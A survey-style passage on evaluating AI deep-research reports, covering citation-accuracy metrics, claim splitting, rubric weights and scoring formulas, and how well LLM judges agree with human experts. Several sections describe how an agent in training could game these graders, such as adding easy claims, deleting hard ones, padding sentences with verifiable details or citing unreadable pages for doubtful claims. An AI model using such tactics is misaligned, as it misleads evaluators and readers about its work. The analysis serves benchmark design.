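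When a judge disagrees with an expert about a technical claim, the expert may be wrong. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists working without assistance were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The project therefore treats its human labels as open to revision.

### Why easy true claims raise the score

FACT would not rank A first even with a perfect judge, because C scores higher on both measures, with 95% accuracy to A's 90% and 38 supported citations to A's 18. Ranking by accuracy does at least put B last, which none of the simple source counts could do.

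Arithmetic explains why C has the higher accuracy. Suppose a report has n citations, s of which are supported, and the agent considers adding a claim whose citation has probability q of being supported. Adding the claim would change the expected accuracy from s/n to (s + q)/(n + 1), which is an increase exactly when q > s/n. So a new claim raises expected accuracy whenever the probability that its citation is supported exceeds the report's current accuracy.

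For A, the threshold is 0.9. The founding date of a boiler manufacturer, taken from the company's own history page, might have a q of 0.99, so adding it raises the expected score. An estimate of running costs at −15°C, which the agent has to piece together from test data, might have a q of 0.8. Adding that estimate lowers the expected score, even though the reader needs it. For the same reason, an agent can raise its accuracy by deleting difficult claims.

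Each easy claim raises accuracy by less as the report grows. The change in expected accuracy is (q − s/n)/(n + 1), so the first certain claim added to A raises it by about half a percentage point. Twenty such claims take A to 95%, and it would need 180 to reach 99%. By contrast, each added claim raises the number of supported citations by q on average, however long the report is, much as each added source raises a score that gives one point per source.

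Repetition is another source of easy claims. FACT blocks the simplest form by merging statements that give the same fact with the same link. *Thomson* (2026) notes that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so it gives a later claim full credit if it follows from one the judge has already verified. This is fair to a writer who doesn't repeat the link in every paragraph. But the final score is an average over all extracted claims, so restating a supported fact could raise it unless the extraction step merges the two statements. Neither method would penalise C, whose added facts are all different.

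### How claims are split

Accuracy also depends on what the extraction step treats as one claim. Suppose a report says, "A 2023 trial in Norway found that heat pumps cost 20% less to run than gas boilers," but the cited source describes such a trial and gives a saving of 12%. If the software keeps the sentence whole, it records one unsupported claim, for an accuracy of 0%. If it splits off the date and the country, it records two supported claims and one unsupported claim, for an accuracy of 67%, even though the figure that matters to the reader is still wrong.

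The same effect could raise A's accuracy without any change to its text. If the software splits each of A's 18 supported claims in two but leaves the two unsupported ones whole, A's accuracy becomes 36/38, or about 95%, the same as C's. An agent in training could also learn to add easily verified dates, places and names to its sentences, so that each hard fact is accompanied by several easy ones.

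A long sentence may contain one small error among several correct facts, so checking every sentence whole is not a good solution. But splitting sentences can also damage the claims. For example, "It fell by 12%" can't be checked without knowing what fell. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) warn in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-check, and note that there is no standard way to compare extraction methods. Two published accuracy figures may therefore differ partly because the software split the text differently.

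### Paywalled pages and weak sources

If a publisher blocks the software, the judge may receive a login page instead of an article. Leung and colleagues' instructions give a score of 0 to any fact that the judge cannot verify. If the pages behind three of A's 18 good citations are unreadable, A's accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, although the report hasn't changed.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues mark technical failures separately from mismatched evidence. Their software also downloads PDFs, looks for further sources when the first ones are not enough, and hands unresolved claims to a model that can search. If a grader instead drops the three unreadable citations from the calculation, A scores 15/17, or 88%. That is fairer to A but easier to exploit. If A's two unsupported claims had cited unreadable pages, dropping them would give A a perfect score. Training with this rule could teach a model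 to cite pages that the judge cannot open for its doubtful claims. Reporting the share of unreadable pages next to the accuracy would at least make such a shift visible.

A readable page can still be a poor source. If a heat-pump manufacturer promises in a brochure to halve heating bills, a report that repeats the promise and links to the brochure has a fully supported claim. FACT would count the link as an effective citation, with the same weight as a link to an independent field trial. DEER separately measures how reliable and how varied the references are. Searching for other evidence, as *DeepResearchEval* does, can also expose a false claim that its own source supports. Both remedies require the judge to do more than compare a sentence with a page, and *DeepFact*'s result suggests that human specialists would often struggle to say whether the judge's verdict was right.

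### Missing facts

A citation check doesn't catch missing facts. To catch them, a grader needs a list of the facts the report should include, which it can use to compute recall. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Jafari and colleagues measured precision and recall together, giving more weight to more relevant and important facts. Models did markedly better on precision than on recall.

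Adding recall helps expose gaps, but it doesn't put A ahead of C. If the ten rubric criteria for the invented reports stand in for the necessary facts, and the judge is strict, all three reports have a recall of 60%. Combining this with citation accuracy in an F1 score gives 0.72 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.74 for C. C's irrelevant claims raise its citation accuracy without lowering its recall.

Judges also have trouble noticing that something is missing. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and had GPT-4.1 grade them with criteria that described each type of error. GPT-4.1 detected 57% of 44 missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) but only 2% of 226 omissions. The researchers had already reworded the omission criterion because GPT-4.1 kept misreading it.

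*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the grading of clinical notes and adds two cautions about measuring it. All 98 of the clinicians' reference notes differed materially from the visit transcripts, so an expert's answer key can also have gaps. One rule for flagging omissions flagged 98.7% of the notes that had none, and a high detection rate is of little use with that many false positives.

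A report can state a required fact correctly but link it to the wrong page. A rubric judge that reads only the report cannot detect this misattribution. *RubricAtlas* (2026) includes factual and citation accuracy among its grading rules, but its judge has no web access, so that rule covers only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge. If A's agent shuffled the links among its 20 claims, such a judge would probably give the report the same score.

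## How rubrics are written and turned into a score

Benchmark designers choose a rubric's criteria, how specific to make them, how much weight to give each one, and the formula that turns the judge's verdicts into a score. These choices vary widely between benchmarks and can change which report scores highest.

### Criteria written by people

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at the data-labelling company Scale AI, had people write every criterion in their benchmark. The benchmark has 101 research requests, on subjects from business planning to history, and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per request. One person drafts a request and its criteria. A second person comments on the draft, and the two revise it until both are satisfied. A third then reviews it independently and makes any final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request.

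The "experts" who wrote the rubrics were people with a strong background in science or technology who were good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them. For example, an engineer who reads a lot of history could have written the rubric for a historical question.

Many criteria check for what the user explicitly requested. Others check for what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The rest cover how well the report combines its sources, uses references, communicates and follows instructions. Missing unstated expectations and combining sources poorly together accounted for 45–50% of the agents' failures.

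Other benchmarks let a language model help write the rubrics. For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, 26 professionals including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts drafted rubrics in conversation with a model. Each rubric took 45 to 60 minutes and at least six exchanges, and a second expert then reviewed it. The researchers then ran Perplexity's own agent on the task. If it scored above 90%, they suspected that the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and sent the task back to the first expert. About 45% of the tasks were sent back.

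This test keeps the benchmark from being so easy that every agent gets nearly full marks, but it also ties the criteria to one agent's mistakes. That should have put Perplexity's agent at a disadvantage, but it still came first in the company's results, with 70.5%.

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a larger role. Its 65 questions concern unsettled problems in AI research, and the paper argues that a model can't reliably write criteria for these by itself, because recognising a valuable insight takes expertise. It still used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract the key insights from laboratory discussions, papers and other material. AI researchers then checked the list, added what was missing and turned it into weighted criteria. An insight that Claude overlooked would enter the rubric only if a researcher noticed the gap. Sharma and colleagues avoided model drafts for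 this reason, since reviewers may anchor on them. The worry is plausible, but the size of the effect is unclear.

### How specific to make a criterion

Narrow criteria leave less to the judge's discretion than broad ones. A broad criterion might ask whether a report "discusses maintenance costs", while a narrow one might ask whether it "gives a yearly maintenance cost for both a heat pump and a gas boiler". Report B's remark that the costs "vary considerably" arguably meets the broad criterion but clearly fails the narrow one.

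Splitting a criterion into narrower ones can also change the weights by accident. Suppose the maintenance criterion in the ten-item rubric is replaced with three: a figure for the heat pump, a figure for the boiler and a comparison. Maintenance then accounts for three of twelve criteria, or a quarter of the score instead of a tenth.

A narrow criterion also rewards only what its author thought of, so a report that makes the case with different evidence may get no credit. Benchmark designers limit this problem by choosing questions with fairly predictable answers. *DRACO*'s filter, for example, keeps only tasks for which several experts would agree on what a good answer looks like. This makes the scores more dependable but also a poorer guide to performance on open-ended questions, where good reports differ most.

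Sharma and colleagues tested how the wording of a criterion affects the judge. Nine annotators graded the 303 reports that three agents had written for the 101 requests, and the researchers compared the annotators' verdicts with those of language models. They measured agreement by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

The criteria often include a few examples in parentheses, such as the name of a study that would count. Removing these examples lowered agreement on yes-or-no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement much more, from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

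Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. Their experiment shows that a model can make a good rubric worse by elaborating on it. But if the annotators graded against the original wording, a rewritten criterion with a slightly different meaning would cause disagreement even with a perfect judge. The experiment also doesn't test criteria that a model writes from scratch.

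### Weights

Sharma and colleagues weight each rubric criterion from −5 to 5. A criterion weighted 4 or 5 is mandatory, and a report that fails it is fundamentally flawed. Weights of 1 to 3 mark optional qualities. Negative weights mark faults, from −1 for a small tangent to −5 for an error that makes the report harmful or invalidates its reasoning.

A report can fail a mandatory criterion and still earn a respectable score. Suppose a rubric gives weight 5 to saying which heating system costs less to run, and weight 1 to each of five useful details. A report that only answers the question scores 0.5, and so does one that includes all five details but never answers it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also analyse failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately, since a score of 60% could reflect either a dangerous gap or a lack of polish.

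*DRACO* has much harsher penalties. No positive weight exceeds 20, but a report can lose 500 points for dangerous medical advice, enough to cancel almost anything else it earned. Outside medicine, penalties typically range from 10 to 25 points.

The exact weights may not matter much for ranking products. *DRACO* also reports a pass rate, which counts every criterion equally, and its seven systems rank in the same order by pass rate as by weighted score. The weights may still matter in training, where each report's score is the reward, because individual scores can change a lot even when averages over 100 tasks leave the ranking unchanged.

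### Yes-or-no verdicts and partial credit

A judge can give a binary verdict (met or not met) or a ternary one that adds "partially met", usually worth half the criterion's weight. Sharma and colleagues scored the 2025 products they tested both ways, converting the ternary verdicts to binary by counting "partially met" as "not met".

| Agent | Ternary score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
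| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Partial credit raised every score by 6 to 8 points without changing the agents' ranking. It also made the judges agree less with people. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 on binary verdicts and from 0.53 to 0.57 on three-way verdicts that allowed partial credit. Some of this drop is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.5 with two. Still, there is little sign that the third option adds useful information about the agents.

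Sharma and colleagues report that, even on binary verdicts, the best agreement between humans was 12 to 17 points higher than the agreement between judges and humans. The judges disagreed with people less often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones. Disagreements were slightly more frequent on criteria about references and about combining sources, relative to how common each type of criterion was.

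Longer reports also tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity, whose reports were much shorter. A correlation of 0.28 means length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports contain more of what the rubric asks for, but acknowledge that the judges might also be biased toward length. They say that separating the two explanations would require varying the length while keeping the information constant.

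### The scoring formula

Rubrics often express an absence criterion as a fault with a negative weight, for example "the report contains irrelevant material", weight −2. A report does well by not meeting it. A general formula for combining such criteria with presence criteria is

score = (p + a) / (P + N)

where P is the total weight of the presence criteria and p is the weight of those the report meets. N is the total weight of the negative criteria, ignoring the minus signs, and a is the weight of those the report avoids. The score is always between 0 and 1.

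The ten presence criteria for the invented reports each have a weight of 1. Adding the criterion for irrelevant material, which has a weight of −2, brings the denominator to 12. A has no irrelevant material, so it scores (6 + 2)/12, or 0.67. C gets nothing for the new criterion and scores 6/12, or 0.50. If the judge decides that some of B's added text is irrelevant too, B scores 8/12 or 6/12.

Sharma and colleagues and *DRACO* instead subtract the weight of each fault from the points earned and divide by P alone, so A scores 6/10 and C scores (6 − 2)/10. The table compares the results.

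| | A | B (lenient judge) | B (strict judge) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten presence criteria | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| With the −2 criterion, general formula | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the −2 criterion, faults subtracted | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The new criterion puts A ahead of C, which neither citation accuracy nor the number of supported citations could do. With the strict judge, it also puts A ahead of B. With the lenient judge, A and B tie, but any weight heavier than −2 would put A ahead. At −3, A scores 9/13 and B scores 8/13. However, a heavier weight also means that the judge's mistakes change the score more. If the judge wrongly found irrelevant material in A, A's score would drop to 6/13, or 0.46.

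The result for B depends on what "irrelevant" means. B's passage on maintenance costs is shallow but still about heating bills. If the judge finds all of B's added text relevant, B avoids the penalty and scores 0.83 or 0.67, which puts it ahead of A or level with it. Penalizing B reliably would require a different criterion, such as one against unsupported claims, and a judge that can check the sources.

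A yes-or-no penalty also doesn't grow with the amount of irrelevant material. C loses the same two points for 1,500 words on refrigeration as it would for one paragraph.

For a single rubric, the two formulas always rank reports in the same order. A score of S with faults subtracted becomes (10S + 2)/12 under the general formula, which compresses the scale. A blank page avoids every fault, so the general formula gives it 2/12, or 0.17, while the subtracting formula gives it 0. When scores are averaged over many questions, the two formulas can rank agents differently, because the amount of compression varies from rubric to rubric.

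The general formula works badly with very large penalties. Suppose a rubric has presence criteria worth 300 points in total and one criterion of weight −500 for dangerous advice. A blank page would score 500/800, or 0.63, and all harmless reports would fall between 0.63 and 1. Subtracting the penalty avoids this problem, but a dangerous report could then score far below zero. *DRACO* therefore raises any negative score to 0, which keeps one terrible report from dominating the average. However, further errors then don't lower the score of a report already at 0.

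*DRACO*'s pass rate is the general formula with every weight set to 1 or −1. Of its 3,934 criteria, 415 are negative, so a blank page, which meets none of them, would pass about 11% of all the criteria.

### Criteria written by language models

The strongest argument for having models write the criteria is that it saves people's time. At 28 hours per request, people would need 280,000 hours to write rubrics for 10,000 training questions. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to produce about 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria in 75 research fields.

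One method starts from published survey articles so that the criteria reflect expert knowledge. A model reads a section of a survey, writes a question that the section answers, and summarises the answer. It then writes one set of criteria from the question and the summary, and another from the question alone. After removing duplicates, it ranks the criteria by importance and keeps up to eight. About 61% of the criteria in the final rubrics come from the surveys. The model also discards questions whose answers would vary too much between experts.

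Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked a sample of the criteria in eight fields. They thought about 85% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer, whether or not the model had used the survey to write them. The survey helped more in preventing bad criteria. When the model wrote from memory, 11% of its criteria were empty, unclear or wrong, and some required the answer to cite a paper that doesn't exist. An agent could meet such a criterion only by inventing the same citation. The final rubrics leave out any paper that the software couldn't find on Google Scholar.

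Even a criterion that names a real paper may be too narrow. One requires the answer to cite a particular 2015 study linking endometriosis with heart disease. The best system fully met only about 11% of these citation criteria, but an answer could fail one of them while citing an equally good study.

The instructions in the main test asked for answers of about 250 words. When Yifei and colleagues removed this limit for 225 questions, the average answer from Perplexity's agent grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and its coverage of the criteria rose from 76% to 85%. The longer answers were probably more informative, but the score depends only on coverage, so it can't show whether the gain was worth reading five times as much text.

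RACE, the other evaluation method in Du and colleagues' benchmark, gives the model even more control. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a new rubric for every task under four fixed headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It sets the weights of the headings several times and averages them, then writes weighted criteria under each. Next, it reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. If the weighted totals are T for the report and R for the reference, the final score is

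T / (T + R)

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to score every report highly when grading them one at a time.

This formula compresses differences between reports. If a reference report scores 0.80 on the ten presence criteria, A gets 0.60/1.40, or 0.43, and B gets 0.50 from the lenient judge. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07. On this scale, where 50 matches the reference, the commercial agents Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok scored 48.9, 47.0, 42.3 and 40.2. Perplexity's score is only 7.7 points below 50, but it corresponds to roughly 73% of the reference's total.

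Xu and colleagues' benchmark calculates the share of the total weight that a report earns, and it has so few criteria per question that meeting one or two more can raise a score considerably. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore accepted gaps of up to 30 points on this benchmark, but only up to 10 on RACE, when they collected reports of similar quality.

A more serious objection to RACE, which Sharma and colleagues also raise, is that it is circular. Gemini's research agent wrote the reference reports, a Gemini model wrote the criteria and did the judging, and Gemini's agent came first. Gemini may still have deserved first place, since it also came first on Sharma and colleagues' human-written criteria and second on Xu and colleagues' benchmark, with 69% to OpenAI's 70%. Gemini and OpenAI scored well above Perplexity on all three benchmarks, but the small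 gap between the top two on RACE is weak evidence that Gemini's agent was better than OpenAI's.

Du and colleagues tested which parts of RACE were useful by comparing its preferences with those of experts on 50 tasks in Chinese. Four agents answered each task, which gives 300 pairs of reports.

| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the report directly | 58.9% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.6% |
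| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |

Two experts agreed 68.4% of the time. Having written criteria seems to have helped the most and the reference report somewhat less, while the weights made almost no difference. With only 300 pairs, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, so the evidence for tailoring the criteria to each task is weaker than the evidence for having criteria at all.

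Results are also harder to reproduce if the model writes different criteria for the same task each time. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* adds structured checklists to the same 100 tasks, partly to address this.

None of these experiments compares an expert's rubric with a model's for the same questions. A model's rubric is cheaper, and Yifei and colleagues' annotators found most of its criteria reasonable. But rating criteria individually wouldn't reveal whether the rubric had left out the most important one.

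### Learning to write rubrics from human preferences

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write rubrics that predict which of two reports people prefer. They used preferences because people find it easier to say which report is better than to write a rubric. Sixteen experts supplied the preferences, and three of them compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports.

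During training, the model writes several rubrics for each question, and a judge uses each rubric to score two reports on that question. A rubric earns a reward of +1 if the report that most experts preferred gets the higher score, and −1 if it doesn't. The model also gains reward when another model rates the rubric as coherent and complete, and loses reward when the rubric breaks the required format.

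The researchers kept about a tenth of the questions for testing. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scores each report without a rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rubric, before training | 58.5% |
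| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rubric, after training | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from writing a rubric first, whereas criteria helped a lot in Du and colleagues' test. The pairs here were probably harder to judge, because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question. Training on preferences helped more, and let a small model write more predictive rubrics than GPT-5 did.

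Individual experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of the comparisons. The test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one person's opinion, so a good enough rubric could exceed 71.4%, although Lv and colleagues treat that figure as a practical upper bound.

Lv and colleagues also used the learned rubrics as the reward for training a research agent. The agent scored 49.3 on RACE, compared with 43.4 for the same agent trained with GPT-5's rubrics. The improvement is large for RACE's narrow scale, but RACE is itself a model-written rubric, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the new reports.

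The choice of report pairs may also have limited what the rubric writer learned about padding. Before the experts saw any reports, human reviewers and a language model removed those with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or facts listed without coherent reasoning. This made the remaining comparisons more informative about subtle differences, but the experts rarely had to choose between a report like A and an obviously padded one, so the training did little to reward criteria against padding.

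## How judge models are tested against human experts

Researchers test a judge by comparing its grades with experts' grades of the same reports. Huang and colleagues did this at two levels. They compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 individual verdicts from 12 reports. They also had three experts rate 72 reports from six agents on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared those ratings with the benchmark's final scores. The level matters because a judge can rank agents well while often being wrong about individual reports.

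### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree, but it is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If experts find that some reports meet 90 of 100 criteria, a useless judge that marks every criterion as met still agrees with them 90% of the time.

Macro-F1 exposes this judge. Its F1 score is 0.95 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so the average is only 0.47. Cohen's kappa exposes it too, by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

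κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if both sides kept their totals for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. For the useless judge, p and c are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

Two judges with similar raw agreement can have quite different kappas. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. With only 100 samples, part of that gap may be due to chance.

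For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. A judge that gives every report exactly 20 points more than the experts do still has a perfect correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also had a kappa close to that between human annotators.

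### A correct ranking from wrong verdicts

When experts compare reports instead of scoring them, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the report the experts prefer. For rankings of whole agents, researchers use a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the number of agent pairs the judge puts in the same order as the experts, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Spearman's correlation has the same range but gives more weight to large displacements, so one agent seven places off counts for more than seven agents each one place off.

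Suppose agents X, Y and Z each answer four questions, and the experts and a judge model rank the three reports on each question from best to worst.

| Question | Experts' order | Judge's order | Pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | X and Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y | Y and Z |
| 3 | X, Z, Y | X, Y, Z | Y and Z |
| 4 | Y, X, Z | X, Y, Z | X and Y |

The judge doesn't match the experts' full order on any question, and it misjudges four of the 12 pairs, for a pairwise accuracy of 67%. But the experts and the judge both give X seven wins, Y four and Z one, so their overall rankings of the agents are identical. Kendall's tau is 1 for the overall rankings but averages only 0.33 within individual questions.

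Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. Their benchmark's ranking of six agents had a tau of 0.40 with the experts' ranking, or 0.60 on the comparisons where the experts agreed with each other. For individual reports, the figures were 0.25 and 0.36. Leaving out one agent, Elicit, raised the figures for ranking agents to 0.70 and 1.00. The experts tended to rank Elicit's reports lower than the judge did, possibly because the researchers had reformatted them. So a perfect rank correlation can depend on which agents are in the test.

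In the invented example, the judge's errors cancel out because each agent gains as much from them as it loses. Errors that always favour the same agent don't cancel, but a ranking of a few agents may not reveal them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The best two judges each had a tau of 0.889, equivalent to two pairs in the wrong order, and the worst had 0.167, equivalent to 15. Purely random errors could have produced any of these results, so nine systems are too few to tell whether the errors were random.

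A developer should therefore test a judge at the level at which it will be used. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the ranking of judges changed substantially when they were tested on single answers instead of whole systems. A leaderboard only has to rank systems correctly, but training rewards individual reports, so a judge that ranks systems perfectly but has 67% pairwise accuracy would give the model the wrong signal on a third of its comparisons.

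### How much experts agree with each other

Benchmark designers often compare a judge's agreement with experts to the agreement between two experts. A judge can exceed the experts' agreement and still have room to improve. RACE's judge agreed with experts on 71% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 68%. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 80%. Under these assumptions, a judge at 71% is right more often than a single expert but still wrong on about one pair in seven.

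The majority view of several experts is a better standard than one expert's view, because individual mistakes partly cancel. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs of research reports, a very small sample. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%.

Agreement also depends on whether experts see the judge's verdict before grading. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's score and reasoning for each of 254 criteria and called 97.5% of the judgments reasonable. People may accept a plausible verdict that they would not have reached on their own, so this figure is not comparable with one from experts who graded first.

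Judges may also agree less with experts who know the subject better. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge matched experts' preferences on 65% of pairs when the experts chose questions close to their own fields, but on 57% when they wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. The samples were small (60 and 75 pairs), but the result fits the researchers' view that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

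### DeepResearch RewardBench

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test judges of research reports. It groups 866 reports into 331 comparisons: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in a set answer the same question, and their lengths differ by at most 10% once web addresses are removed, so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longest. The 19 judges include general language models, mostly from 2025, and reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score. The table shows some of the results.

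| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 33% |
| Best reward model (Llama-3.1-70B) | 66% | 70% | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 78.9%. GPT-4.1 was better at comparing two reports but much worse with three.

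These judges saw the competing reports together. When they scored each report alone, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of about 25 points. The scores clustered at a few round values, most often 80 and 85, so many pairs tied, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Part of the drop therefore reflects coarse scoring rather than a preference for the worse report. But when the scores are used in training, a tie still gives the better report no advantage.

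In direct comparisons, changing the order of the reports shifted accuracy by up to 7 points. Removing the web addresses from every report made little difference, but this test doesn't show what would happen if one report had far more links than the other.

Liu and colleagues also examined 52 wrong verdicts by three of the judges, taken from 20 hard cases. In 33 of them (63.5%), the judge based its choice on features outside the rubric. Four (7.7%) came from favouring length or structure, four from overlooking bad or missing citations, and four from gaps in the judge's knowledge. In the remaining seven, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no reasoning. In one of the citation errors, Gemini chose a report with no references over one with 40. It wrote that the chosen report's sources might not be real but still credited the report for precise figures, such as a 60.82% reduction in power use. In one of the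 length cases, DeepSeek-V3 chose a report four times as long as its rival. This is surprising because the benchmark matches reports by length, though web addresses may account for most of the difference.

The 33 errors are weaker evidence of bad judging than they seem, because the judges had to compare the reports without the rubric. One question was whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation (training on a larger model's output). The rubric gave a third of its weight to explaining why distillation works better. All three judges preferred a report that missed those points but cited 32 distinct sources and gave concrete experimental results. The report counted as correct kept citing the same paper and blog post. An expert could reasonably have agreed with the judges.

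The labels are not independent expert opinions, because they began as rubric scores from two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Three PhD-level annotators then independently ranked each set, agreeing 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. They discarded sets they could not agree on, and the researchers removed cases where the human assessment completely contradicted the rubric score. Removing those contradictions probably favours judges that resemble the two models.

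Liu and colleagues reply that neither of those models was among the judges tested. However, the winning judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, which did best on pairs, had helped score some of the reports early on. The 78.9% therefore measures agreement with rubric scores that people had checked. Agreement with experts who started from the reports alone could be lower.

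### A benchmark with expert labels

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took the reference judgments for their benchmark, described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, from people. Its six datasets include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing, with an average length of over 9,000 tokens. They tested eight judges in four set-ups: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as a model answer, and with both.

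The average accuracy was 56%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%, and only 12 of the 32 combinations exceeded 60%. Some of these judges, such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are newer than Liu and colleagues', so the low scores don't simply reflect old judges. But Chen and colleagues also counted a verdict as wrong if the text was too long for the judge or the judge refused to grade it because of a safety policy, so accuracy here doesn't measure taste alone. Where experts could call a tie, the judge also had to predict the tie exactly.

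Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on the research reports from Du and colleagues' benchmark, but lowered it on the medical reviews and on the content of the scientific surveys. The choice of measure also affected which judge looked best. Qwen3-32B with a rubric had the highest rank correlations, but its accuracy was only 56%.

Some judges were very sensitive to the order of the two texts. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself half the time when the texts swapped places. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 79% of the creative-writing pairs, so it was choosing largely by position. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of the medical reviews, and Kimi-K2.6 on 23%. Running each comparison in both orders at least reveals the problem, but it takes twice as many judgments.

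One of the failures resembles report B. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The model's report was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly described the software's general features, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87.

### A separate method for each quality

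A single overall score encourages this kind of error. Wang and colleagues found that when a judge rated reports on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. In slides for a conference talk, they put the figure below 50% for a scale from 1 to 5. The judge tended to rate a report favourably overall and then stop checking for faults. Wang and colleagues therefore split quality into six parts and chose a method for each.

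| Quality | What the judge does | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers ten fixed yes-or-no questions | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers yes-or-no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions, each of which can lower the score | 82.0% |
| Citation of claims | Lists claims with missing or mismatched citations | 85.9% |
| Depth | Compares the report with a baseline report | 92.5% |
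| Citation accuracy | Opens the links and checks the claims attached to them | 87.1% |

Replacing one impression with specific questions probably helps, but the percentages overstate how much and don't all measure the same thing. For presentation, an expert answered 300 questions, then read the answers and reasoning of three judges and said which they preferred. The 98.3% is the share of questions on which the expert preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both. Those two judges gave opposite answers about 16% of the time, and because the questions were yes-or-no, one of them had to match the expert each time. Individually, they scored 95% and 85%. Since the benchmark averages their verdicts, 90% is a fairer figure.

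The 92.5% for depth also counts a preference for either judge, over just 40 comparisons.

In the test of consistency, people confirmed 82% of 128 contradictions that the judges had listed. Both this figure and the 85.9% for the citation of claims measure precision, so neither shows how many faults the judges missed. A judge that listed only the most obvious fault in each report could score close to 100%.

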